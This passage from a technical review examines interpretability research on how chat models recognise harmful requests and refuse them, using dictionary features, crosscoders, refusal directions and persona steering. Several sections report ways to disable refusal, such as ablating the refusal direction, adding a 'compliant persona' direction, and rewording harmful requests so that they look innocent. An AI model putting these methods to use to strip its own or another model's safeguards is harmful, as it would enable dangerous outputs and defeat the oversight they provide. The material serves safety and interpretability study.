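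The best entries in the two dictionaries also responded to different things, although both dictionaries described the same model. The best entry in the conversation dictionary was active at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal, and ablating it stopped refusals slightly more effectively than ablating the refusal direction. The entry closest to the refusal direction in the web-text dictionary responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" as they appeared. A researcher with only the web-text dictionary might have concluded that the model represented harmful content but not harmful requests.

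The likely reason is that web text contains many mentions of bombs but few requests to an assistant for help making one. A dictionary has a limited number of entries, and training assigns them to whatever reduces the error most often.

This weakens the evidence from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The comparison changed the text but kept the model at the same stage of training, so the shortage may only show that refusals are rare in pretraining text. A more informative test would be to train a dictionary on the base model's activations as it processes conversations.

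The 2024 experiment included this test for Qwen 1.5 0.5B. A dictionary trained on the base model with conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with web text. It also had an entry closer to that direction than any in the web-text dictionary. Something close to the refusal direction therefore existed in this model before finetuning, which counts against the first meaning of "new". The result may not hold for other models, since Qwen 1.5 0.5B behaved differently from the others when researchers ablated the base model's refusal direction in chat models.

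A dictionary trained on a base model can also contain a refusal feature. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) applied a dictionary trained on the base version of Qwen3 1.7B to the finetuned version. Only one of the entries that made up the refusal direction there produced the opening word of a refusal, and the direction's causal effect came through that word. But the paper compared refusals with wrong answers, so these refusals may have been admissions of ignorance. The result concerns the feature that produces a refusal, which could predate finetuning even if the feature that recognises a harmful request is new.

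### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, which can fit a single dictionary to two models at once. Both models read the same text. Each entry has one strength on each token, shared by the two models, but a separate vector for each model:

base activation ≈ offset + f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

chat activation ≈ offset + f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …

Here f is an entry's strength, b is its vector in the base model and c is its vector in the chat model. If the chat model represents a concept and the base model does not, the entry's b should shrink to almost nothing. Researchers compare the lengths of the two vectors:

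Δ = ½ × (1 + (length of c − length of b) / the greater of the two lengths).

Δ is 0.5 when b and c are equally long. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call an entry "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9, meaning b is at most a fifth as long as c. They trained crosscoders with 73,728 entries on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat model, using web text and conversations.

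With the original training method, 3,176 entries came out as chat-only. Most of these labels were wrong, for two reasons that follow from the penalty on active entries. For each entry the penalty is

f × (length of b + length of c).

The penalty can remove a concept from the base model's side even when the base model weakly represents it. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and the penalty has a weight of 0.3. Including the concept on the base side would reduce the squared error by 0.1², or 0.01, but add 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03, to the penalty. The crosscoder gets a lower loss by setting b to zero, so the concept looks chat-only.

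The penalty also doesn't discourage duplicates. If both models represent a concept equally, one shared entry with two vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 at a strength of 1. Two entries, one for each model, have penalties of 1 + 0 and 0 + 1, for the same total of 2. The crosscoder can therefore split a shared concept into a "chat-only" entry and a "base-only" one without increasing the penalty.

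To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each entry's chat vector was present in the base model's activations on the tokens where the entry was active, then divided this by the same measurement for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They calculated the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction, where duplicates show up, and for its leftover error, where wrongly removed concepts show up.

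They also changed the training method. BatchTopK, as the new method is called, drops the penalty on vector length and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest entries for each batch of text. A duplicate pair then uses up two places where one shared entry would use one. The table counts a chat-only label as false if the ratio was above 0.6:

| Base and chat versions of | Original method: chat-only entries | False | BatchTopK: chat-only entries | False |
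|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |

A label that isn't classed as "false" may still be wrong, since a ratio of 0.5 means that the base model has half as much of the concept. Only 13 of the original 3,176 entries for Gemma 2 2B passed a stricter test that required both ratios to be below 0.2, compared with 301 of the 3,176 BatchTopK entries with the highest Δ. An independently trained crosscoder from *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* had the same errors, so they did not come from one team's settings.

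Counts of chat-only features made before this correction are therefore weak evidence that finetuning created new concepts. The corrected entries do seem to affect the chat model's predictions. Minder and colleagues added the contributions of selected entries to the base model's activations, then ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 BatchTopK entries closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions early in its answers, while adding the other half closed 6%.

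### Chat-only features for refusal

Among the 134 chat-only entries for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues describe several related to refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, with an activity of 75.8 on "How to build a bomb?" and zero on a remark about disliking French people. Another responds to stereotypes, with an activity of zero on the bomb question and 47.9 on the remark. A third responds to sensitive content generally, including the harmless question "Should sex hurt?" A fourth becomes active after the model has refused.

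Adding the first two entries to the question "How do I make cheese?" produced different objections. With the harmful-instructions entry, the model replied that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With the stereotype entry, at five times its highest normal activity, the answer began with a warning about harmful stereotypes. Both times, the model then explained how to make cheese. This is a single prompt, but it suggests that the entries influence what kind of objection the model raises.

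Finetuning may have produced several intermediate categories of harmful request, rather than adding one general feature to the particular harms learned in pretraining. The entries for harmful instructions and for stereotypes are broader than a concept such as explosives but narrower than harmful requests as a whole. These categories may have formed because chat models refuse different kinds of request in different words. The refusal-related features in Claude 3.5 Haiku also fall into loose groups, which is consistent with finetuning producing several categories.

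The entries also help test whether the feature is new in the third sense. If the base model already had the same general features and finetuning only gave them new effects, the base model's activations should contain them on the same text. For the four entries that respond to kinds of request or content, the ratio was 0.15 to 0.25 for the crosscoder's reconstruction and about zero or slightly negative for the leftover error. Their vectors in the base model were 13% to 17% as long as in the chat model. At this layer, the base model represented these categories weakly at most. This is the most direct evidence so far for the hypothesis's second claim, that the general feature is missing before finetuning.

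This evidence comes from one layer of a small model, and it also depends on where in the text the researchers looked. Between 27% and 54% of the four entries' activity fell on the special tokens of the chat template. A chat model learns in finetuning to gather information about the request at those tokens. A base model that had rarely seen them could represent the harm at the request's question mark instead, and a crosscoder comparing the two models token by token would register a difference even though both represented the harm. Arditi and colleagues found that the chat model's refusal direction separates harmful from harmless instructions in base models at an ordinary line break.

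### A new direction, or many old ones

A chat-only label counts against the third meaning of "new", but it does not show which of the first two applies. The ratio uses only the tokens where an entry is active. Suppose the base model used a direction for crime novels, and finetuning made the same direction active on harmful requests instead. A crosscoder could assign one entry to the requests and another to the novels. The entry for the requests would have a ratio of zero, because the base model's direction is inactive on them, so the entry would look entirely new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish new features from old ones whose activity has shifted.

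Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues suspected the same problem in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, which compared small Claude-like models before and after finetuning. The crosscoder found nearly equal numbers of features exclusive to each model, and many interpretable features in the two sets responded to similar text. If finetuning mostly added features, the chat model should have had more. As an illustration, the researchers suggest that the base model might have a feature for an assistant declining a request, and finetuning might make a similar feature respond to the user's prompt as well. In artificial data, the crosscoder labeled features as exclusive when both models had them but rarely used them at the same time, and it found equal numbers of these for each model.

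Minder and colleagues found cases that look like this. In the crosscoder trained with the original method, 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only entries had nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two entries were active mainly in different contexts, and in some they were almost never active together. The two models apparently represented some concepts the same way but used them on different text. The researchers do not say whether any of these pairs concerned refusal.

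With BatchTopK, no chat-only entry had nearly the same direction as a shared or base-only entry. This is some evidence against the simplest kind of drift, in which a single old feature moves to harmful requests. It does not contradict the *Feature Drift* result, because a direction can be unlike every old direction and still be a sum of them. For example, the sum of 25 perpendicular directions of equal length has a cosine similarity of only 1/√25, or 0.2, with each one. A crosscoder would list the sum as a new entry, but a base dictionary would reconstruct it perfectly from the 25 old ones. The same harmful-request feature could therefore count as new under one method and old under the other.

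The connection hypothesis is compatible with either answer, but it matters what the old directions represent. In steering experiments, Kissane and colleagues found that adding the chat model's refusal direction to a base model makes it refuse. The later layers of the base models they tested therefore already turned some part of that direction into refusal. That part cannot be new in the first sense, although a harmful-request feature that leads to it could be.

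*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the crosscoder method to models finetuned on narrow data. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare models from different developers. They reserve some of the crosscoder's entries for each model, because an ordinary crosscoder is biased towards shared features and learns exclusive ones late in training. On artificial data where they knew which features were exclusive, this change found more of those features but also produced more false ones. Comparing OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found a feature that controls whether GPT-OSS-20B refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. The two models differed in both pretraining and finetuning, so the feature could have come from either stage.

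But their check on exclusive features would suit the question about refusal. They learn a linear map that converts one model's activations into the other's, without using the crosscoder. They use this map to convert a feature's direction, steer each model with its own version of the direction, and have another language model rate how similar the effects are. If the second model doesn't show a similar effect, the feature is probably exclusive to the first.

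Applied to a base model and its chat model, the check would show whether a harmful-request direction already had its effect before finetuning. A researcher could then look for ordinary text that activates the direction in the base model, to tell whether finetuning created the direction or made an existing one active in new circumstances. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, instead train a dictionary before finetuning and then finetune the dictionary too, so that researchers can follow how each entry changes. With Olmo 3's public checkpoints, either method could also show whether a harmful-request feature first appears in midtraining or in supervised finetuning.

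## How recognising harm leads to refusal in the finished model

The fourth claim of the connection hypothesis is that, in the finished chat model, features for particular harms activate a general representation of harmful requests, which then causes the refusal. Researchers can test this without a base model, by changing the features for one kind of harm and measuring the effect on the general representation and the answer. The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku supports the claim for a few prompts. Experiments on open chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters cover more prompts and more kinds of harm.

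### Tracing refusal back to particular harms

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* works backwards from the refusal direction r in the chat model of Gemma 2 2B. It defines a refusal score, x · r, where x is the activation at layer 15 on the last token before the answer, and calculates the gradient g of this score with respect to the activations at layer 5. Each number in g is the rate at which the score changes as the corresponding number in a layer 5 activation rises. For a dictionary entry with direction d, g · d estimates how much the score would rise for each unit of that entry added. If g were (2, −1) and d were (0.6, 0.8), g · d would be 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so adding 10 units of the entry would raise the score by about 4, provided the later layers respond in proportion.

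The researchers wrote three harmless prompts that they expected to be close to the boundary of refusal. Gemma answered all three. For each prompt, they summed the products over all its tokens and ranked the dictionary entries:

| Prompt | Three entries that would raise the refusal score most |
|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination |
| A laboratory experiment on a new bacterium | Death, infectious disease, medicine |
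| Getting a client to pay for a service | Danger, scams, secrecy |

For the hugging prompt, the entries that would most lower the score were about social gestures, farewells and welcoming visitors. So whether the model moves towards or away from refusing the same request depends on which reading of "hugging" it represents more strongly.

The researchers used steering to confirm that several of these entries can cause a refusal. When they added the sexual-content entry to the tokens of the hugging prompt, Gemma declined to write sexually explicit material. Adding the scam entry to the payment prompt made it decline to explain how to scam people. Adding the refusal direction to the hugging prompt produced a vaguer objection about consent and cultural differences. The concept therefore influenced the reason Gemma gave as well as the refusal.

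However, the ranking leaves out how active each entry was. The sexual-content entry may have been inactive on the original hugging prompt, which would explain why Gemma answered it. The experiment shows that this concept can lead to refusal, but not that ordinary refusals happen this way. The researchers also chose layer 5 arbitrarily and used only three handwritten prompts.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied seven categories of harmful request that the chat models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B refused more than 80% of the time. At each layer, they took the ten dictionary entries whose directions were closest to the refusal direction. They estimated how much each entry contributed to "I", the usual first word of a refusal, and kept the 20 most influential entries for each category. Seven entries in Gemma and ten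 in Llama appeared in the lists for all seven categories. Yeo and colleagues call these refusal features and the remaining entries harm features.

They then set the harm features to minus three times their normal activity and measured the effect on the refusal features at the end of the prompt. As a control, they did the same to a random set of features 100 times as large:

| Measurement | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
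|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal features' activity, harm features suppressed | 48% | 51% |
| Fall in refusal features' activity, random features suppressed | 5% | 19% |
| Drop in the probability of "I", harm features suppressed | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Drop in the probability of "I", random features suppressed | 0.06 | 0.04 |

In another experiment, the researchers suppressed the harm features while holding the refusal features at their original values. This left refusal largely intact in Llama, so the harm features must have worked mostly through the shared refusal features, as the hypothesis requires. In Gemma, suppressing the harm features still had some effect, so some of them may influence refusal by another route.

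These results also bear on the first claim of the hypothesis, because the dictionaries came from the base versions of both models. The base models already used directions that now contribute to the chat models' refusals. This is close to a test of the connection hypothesis against the weaker built-from-scratch account, in which refusals don't depend on the base model's concepts. A full test would also check whether the same dictionary entries responded to the same harms in the base model.

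The way Yeo and colleagues chose the features weakens the result. They considered only features close to the refusal direction r, so suppressing a harm feature can directly remove some of the refusal signal even if the two aren't linked. For example, if a feature has an activity of 5 and a cosine similarity of 0.3 with r, changing its activity to −15 moves the activation 20 units against the feature's direction, and therefore 20 × 0.3 = 6 units against r. The control doesn't account for this because it used random features, which are mostly almost perpendicular to r. Features equally close to r but unrelated to harm would have been a fairer comparison.

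Yeo and colleagues also label features "harm" or "refusal" based only on how many categories share them. A feature that recognises harmful requests in general would appear in all seven lists, so they would have counted it as a refusal feature. Their experiments show that features for particular harms lead to shared features, but not whether those shared features recognise harmful requests or only produce refusals.

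### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate recognising harm from refusing in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of the chat template's closing tokens, in chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Removing the closing tokens lowered the share of harmful instructions the models refused from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2.

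Chat models refuse most harmful instructions and answer most harmless ones, so an average difference between the two groups mixes harm with refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the exceptions. Some were harmful instructions that the model accepted. Others were harmless instructions that it refused, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", which is about a trading strategy. For the activation x of each exception, they calculated

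s = cos(x, mean of refused harmful) − cos(x, mean of accepted harmless).

A positive s means that the exception resembles the harmful instructions that the model refuses. The average results mostly followed this pattern, though in Llama 2 the pattern at the end of the template appeared only in later layers:

| Exception | End of instruction | End of template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Positive | Negative |
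| Harmless but refused | Negative | Positive |

At the end of the instruction, the sign depends on whether the request is harmful, but a few tokens later it depends on whether the model will refuse.

The row for harmless instructions is the weaker evidence, because the refused instructions and some of the accepted ones came from the same collection, XSTest, and a similar style could have brought them closer together. Shared style is a less likely explanation for the row for harmful instructions, because most of the accepted ones came from SORRY-Bench and the refused ones came from two other collections.

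Zhao and colleagues next computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.1. Activations for refused instructions had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those for accepted instructions had an average of −0.14. Directions computed at different tokens could differ for reasons unrelated to harm, so the low similarity alone doesn't show that these two have different roles.

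With ordinary steering, adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective at causing refusal in the other two models.

To distinguish the directions' effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each instruction with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?", which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding a direction that makes the request seem more harmful should produce "Certainly", while adding one that only makes the model more likely to decline should produce "No". On harmless instructions, adding the harmfulness direction changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". On harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal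 direction did not.

The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing than the one for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction makes a model more likely to decline an ordinary request but more likely to answer "yes" to this question, so it can't just be a direction for negative replies. The refusal direction would push the model toward "no" whatever the model represented about harm, because "no" is itself close to a refusal.

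The harmfulness direction also varied more than the refusal direction across kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed both directions separately for each category of harmful instruction. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. The model therefore goes from representations that partly depend on the kind of harm to a more uniform representation of refusal, which is the order the connection hypothesis predicts.

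Many of the harmful instructions that Llama 2 accepted still had positive harmfulness scores, so representing a request as harmful is not enough to make the model refuse. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues finetuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness scores barely changed. These results count against any account in which recognising harm and refusing are the same thing. The connection hypothesis can still hold if the link sometimes fails or depends on other conditions.

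The model may also accept some of these requests because finetuning taught it to. SORRY-Bench includes categories that chat models often answer, and developers may want their models to help with requests that have some potential for harm. The link between recognising harm and refusing would then be working as trained. The score is itself uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues set the boundary between harmful and harmless at zero and acknowledge that the model's own boundary may lie elsewhere.

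Yeo and colleagues compared explicit harmful requests that the model refused with versions reworded to look innocent, which it answered. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rewording reduced the activity of refusal features by 40% but that of harm features by only 10%, so the model still represented most of the harm, but this led to much less refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, it reduced the activity of refusal features by 73% and that of harm features by 49%, so it also interfered with recognition. Models can therefore fail to refuse for different reasons, and the link between recognising harm and refusing was clearly the main problem only in Llama.

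### One refusal direction or many

Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction could control refusal. This seems to fit the idea of one general representation, but it does not rule out several, because their method computes only one direction for each layer and token and could not have found more at the same place.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by their effects. They started with a random direction r and repeatedly adjusted it to reduce

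L = a × L(ablate) + b × L(add) + c × L(retain),

where a, b and c are fixed weights. The first error is low if the model answers harmful requests when r is ablated, and the second is low if it refuses harmless requests when r is added. The third is low if ablating r leaves answers to harmless requests unchanged. In chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the resulting directions controlled refusal about as well as those from difference in means, or better. They also had fewer side effects. Ablating them caused about 40% less damage, on average, to the models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering.

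The researchers then extended the search to cones. A cone contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, with every λ at least 0,

where the b's are perpendicular to one another. If b₁ is (1, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1), the cone includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of more than one dimension in which every direction affects refusal, so the single direction of Arditi and colleagues was not unique.

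Several directions can cause refusal without being separate mechanisms, because they may be steps in the same one. Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction in Llama 3 that both make the model refuse, but one probably represents an earlier step than the other. A cone of refusal directions could contain both. To look for separate mechanisms, Wollschläger and colleagues required that ablating one direction not change how strongly the model represents the other at any layer, which is a stricter criterion than perpendicularity. If one direction were a step on the way to the other, ablating it would weaken the other. They report several directions that meet this criterion, which suggests that the model has parallel routes to refusal.

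This is stronger evidence against a single harmful-request feature than against a general one. The researchers searched for each direction using a mixture of harms, so each could apply to many kinds of harm. Lindsey and colleagues also wrote of harmful-request features in the plural.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) included refusals unrelated to harm. They assembled 11 sets of prompts. Some asked for help with crimes or for hateful text, while others lacked necessary information, required abilities the model doesn't have or treated it as human. For each set, they computed a direction from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

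Yet steering with any of the directions had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. At the strength Joad and colleagues chose for Gemma, every direction made it refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. They conclude that the directions all act as one control for refusal and differ mainly in how the model declines. One direction led to remarks about not being human, another to expressions of confusion, and others to warnings about illegality. But when a model refuses nearly everything, differences in how often the directions cause refusals are hard to detect, so weaker steering would be a better test. The researchers do report that the directions for the non-safety categories took effect somewhat more gradually.

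Their ablation results are harder to interpret. In the text, they report that ablating a direction derived from safety prompts nearly ended safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% for the other kinds. On a combined set of prompts, however, ablating the same direction stopped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, 12.5% of Qwen's and 14.1% of Llama's. These low percentages are hard to reconcile with the text and conflict with *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, in which ablating Gemma 2 9B's own refusal direction stopped all its refusals of harmful prompts.

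A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets worked much better on the combined prompts, stopping 81% of refusals in Gemma, 87% in Qwen and 70% in Llama. This could happen if the 11 directions have a part in common. Suppose each is the sum of a shared part and its own separate part, both of length 1, with all the parts perpendicular to each other. Any two directions would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the range Joad and colleagues observed. Ablating one direction would leave half of an activation's strength along the shared part. Averaging all 11 would shrink the separate parts, so ablating the average would leave only 1/12, or about 8%.

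The features in the models' dictionaries also suggest that different kinds of refusal have something in common. Joad and colleagues identified the ten features most strongly associated with each kind of refusal at the token just before the answer. A small set recurred across kinds, while many others were specific to one or a few. Several of the recurring features were labelled as being about harm when the prompts were harmful, and about inability when the prompts asked for something the model couldn't do, so they probably represent declining in general. The researchers acknowledge that by looking only at that token, they could easily have missed harm-concept features that were active on the words of the request.

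### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

A core shared by all kinds of refusal is more general than the hypothesis requires. It is also active when a prompt is merely unanswerable, so it can't be the harmful-request feature. If that feature exists, it must come between the features for particular harms and this core.

The comparison by Son and colleagues supports this arrangement. They examined which words the shared and differing parts of their directions for the two kinds of refusal make more probable in the last layer. The shared part makes "sorry" and "regret" more probable and "yes" and "sure" less probable. The difference between the directions separates words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". The shared part therefore seems to produce the refusal, and the difference seems to help supply the reason for it.

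They report that each direction has a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.95 with the shared part, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because it follows directly from the similarity between the two directions. The shared part is the direction halfway between them, so if their similarity is c, each has a similarity of √((1 + c)/2) with it. For c = 0.79, the highest measured value, this is 0.95.

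Steering provides separate evidence, as adding either direction generally made the models refuse more of the harmless, answerable prompts. The effect was much larger in Llama than in Gemma. Adding only the part of a direction specific to one kind of refusal shifted the stated reason for refusing towards uncertainty or safety.

Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. The part of the refusal signal specific to ignorance had almost no strength until the last few layers. This order seems to reverse the connection hypothesis, in which the model recognises a particular harm before it forms a general signal to refuse. But they measured activations only at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly refusal. A model could recognise the harm at the words of the request, form a general signal to refuse at the end of the prompt,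 and later use attention to retrieve the reason. The experiments on hugging and scams fit that sequence, since steering a concept in the prompt changed the explanation in the answer.

Their probes also suggest that harm-specific information is present well before the last few layers. Probes trained on refusals from ignorance recognised safety refusals poorly, already in the early layers. If all the information lay in the shared part, the probes should have worked equally well in both directions.

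### Whether refusal depends on the assistant's persona

Whether recognising harm leads to refusal might also depend on the character the model is playing, as refusal in base models seems to. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found that assigning personas through the prompt changed refusal rates in almost all the chat models and datasets it examined. Models given a fascist persona refused 10.5% of the time on average, compared with 3.9% for the ideology with the next highest rate. In these cases, the model may simply have been refusing to play the part.

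Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, looked for the effect in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They computed a "compliant persona" direction from two sets of instructions, one telling the model to give complete, direct answers and the other telling it to withhold information, deflect or refuse. They added this direction at layer 20 while the models answered 313 harmful prompts, then tried to restore refusal in several ways. The figures are the percentages refused:

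| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Persona direction added at layer 20 | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| The same, with the refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6 | 23.0 |
| The same, with the refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8 | 69.6 |
| The same, with the persona direction ablated at layer 22 | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| The same, with a random direction ablated at layer 22 | 1.6 | 32.3 |

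Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a decision to refuse, but that the persona prevents this decision from being expressed in later layers. Their results on harmless prompts support part of this. With the persona direction at layer 20 and the refusal direction at layer 22, neither model refused any of 50 harmless questions. The return of refusals on harmful prompts must therefore have depended on the harm, which the model still represented. The harmless questions were easy, such as what the capital of France is, so harmless prompts with alarming words would be a stronger test.

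The failure of the refusal direction at layer 14 is less informative. In Llama, one safety classifier labelled 98% of the resulting answers unsafe, but the answers averaged only 0.01 out of 3 on a separate check for usable harmful information. The combination probably damaged the text in some other way, and Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding the refusal direction early may cause a separate kind of failure.

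The experiment's design also partly explains why ablating the persona direction restores refusal. The researchers added the direction at layer 20, and ablating it there brought Llama's refusals back to 96.8%, but this largely undoes the intervention. Ablating it at layer 18 had no useful effect because they had not yet added it. The result at layer 22 is more informative, since most refusals still returned after two layers had processed the altered activations. At layer 24, ablation restored only 49.8%. The added direction therefore seems to have most of its effect after layer 22.

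"Persona" may be too broad a name for this direction. Half of the instructions that define it tell the model to be evasive or to refuse, so it contrasts answering with refusing as much as it contrasts one character with another. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, which Zhong and Li consider too small for it to work simply by cancelling the refusal direction. But they added it at three times a reference length, which in Llama subtracts 3 × 0.18 = 0.54 of that length along the refusal direction. Direct cancellation could therefore account for part of the effect.

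If persona does affect the link between recognising harm and refusing, the model could use the same representation for many kinds of harmful request and still not refuse in every character it plays. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed the features for the chat format, the model gave a warning instead of its standard refusal. Zhong and Li ablated the persona direction only after adding it themselves. Ablating it during ordinary refusals would show whether those refusals also depend on it.

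## Why finetuning would connect existing features instead of building new ones

The third claim of the connection hypothesis is that safety finetuning creates links from features for particular harms to a general harmful-request feature. Nobody appears to have recorded such a link forming, and Galichin and colleagues list the training dynamics behind feature drift as an open problem. The argument for the claim relies on how training changes a network's weights and on studies that compared models before and after finetuning on related behaviours.

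### Why active features come first

Finetuning uses gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly at every step to reduce the error. Suppose the model's tendency to refuse is a score z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …, where each a is the activity of a feature and each w is the weight from that feature to the score. For a prompt the model should refuse, one step gives

change in w = η × e × a,

where η is the learning rate and e is the rate at which the error falls as the score rises. If a poison feature has an activity of 2 and a baking feature has an activity of 0, only the weight from the poison feature changes. The rule doesn't single out harm, though. A feature for questions in English is also active and gains weight, until harmless examples push that weight back down.

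To use a feature that doesn't exist yet, training has to build both the weight u that activates it and the weight v from it to the score. The gradient for u is proportional to v, and the gradient for v is proportional to u, so both grow slowly when they are small. If η × e is held constant at 0.1 for simplicity, an existing feature with an activity of 1 and an initial weight of zero contributes 1 to the score after ten steps. If a new feature's input has a strength of 1 and its two weights start at 0.01, each weight grows by 10% a step. After ten steps each is about 0.026, and the feature contributes 0.026², or about 0.0007. In real training, e shrinks as the model learns to refuse, so the new feature's weights receive only small gradients.

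*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes an extreme case in a simplified linear model, where a feature with zero strength at the end of pretraining stays at zero throughout finetuning.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, define a regime in which finetuning hardly changes features at all. The output has to change almost linearly with the weights, and its gradient has to stay about the same as before training. Training on a prompt q then changes the output on another prompt p in proportion to

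K(p, q) = ∇f(p) · ∇f(q),

where ∇f(p) lists how much the output on p changes with each weight. Both gradients come from the pretrained model, so pretraining already determines how far training on one prompt affects another. In experiments on 14 language tasks, finetuning often came close to this regime when the researchers phrased the task as filling in a blank, as in their models' pretraining. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) likewise reports that this similarity between examples stays fairly stable during training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies a related formula to over-refusal, though only to the first token of the answer.

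Longer finetuning can move the weights further from their pretrained values. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, prove an upper limit on that distance. The limit grows in proportion to training time, but levels off if training penalises the model for leaving its pretrained weights. Short or penalised finetuning should therefore stay closer to the regime with fixed features. However, an upper limit doesn't show how far the weights actually move, and Malladi and colleagues found that finetuning does not always stay in that regime.

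The simple rule also needs a correction for Adam, which developers commonly use instead of plain gradient descent. Malladi and colleagues model Adam's early steps as depending on each gradient's sign but not its size. Under this model, two features with activities of 1 and 0.1 would gain equal weight, so their contributions to the score (weight times activity) would differ by a factor of 10, compared with 100 under plain gradient descent. Adam therefore reduces the advantage of strongly active features without removing it, and an inactive feature still gains no weight.

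### A toy model of broad and narrow safety data

A small calculation shows what this rule implies for the choice of safety data. It is only an illustration, not a description of any real model. Let a harmful prompt of category k have the activation

x = s·g + c_k,

where g is a direction shared by all harmful prompts, s is its strength, and c_k is a direction for the category, such as poisons. All these directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The refusal weights w start at zero and take one step on n equally common categories. Since each prompt adds a multiple of its own activation,

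w ∝ s·g + (1/n)(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n).

The refusal score of a new prompt is its dot product with w. With s = 0.5, the scores are:

| Prompt | Score | n = 1 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, from a trained category | s² + 1/n | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| Harmful, from an unseen category | s² | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Harmless, containing only a trained c_k | 1/n | 1 | 0.1 |

With one category, a harmless question about poisons scores four times as high as a request for an unseen kind of harm, so any threshold low enough for the model to refuse the request would also make it refuse the question. With ten categories, a model with a threshold of 0.2 refuses both kinds of harmful prompt and answers the harmless one. Such a threshold exists whenever the number of categories, n, is greater than 1/s², which is 4 for s = 0.5 and 25 for s = 0.2. More examples of the same category would not help, because they multiply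 every score by the same factor.

If harmful prompts shared no direction in the toy model (s = 0), unseen harms would score zero however many categories the data covered. This is a difficulty for the connection hypothesis, because linking separate concepts to refusal would not extend refusal to a new kind of harm. The pretrained model must also represent something that the old and new harms have in common, even if it has no feature for harmful requests in general.

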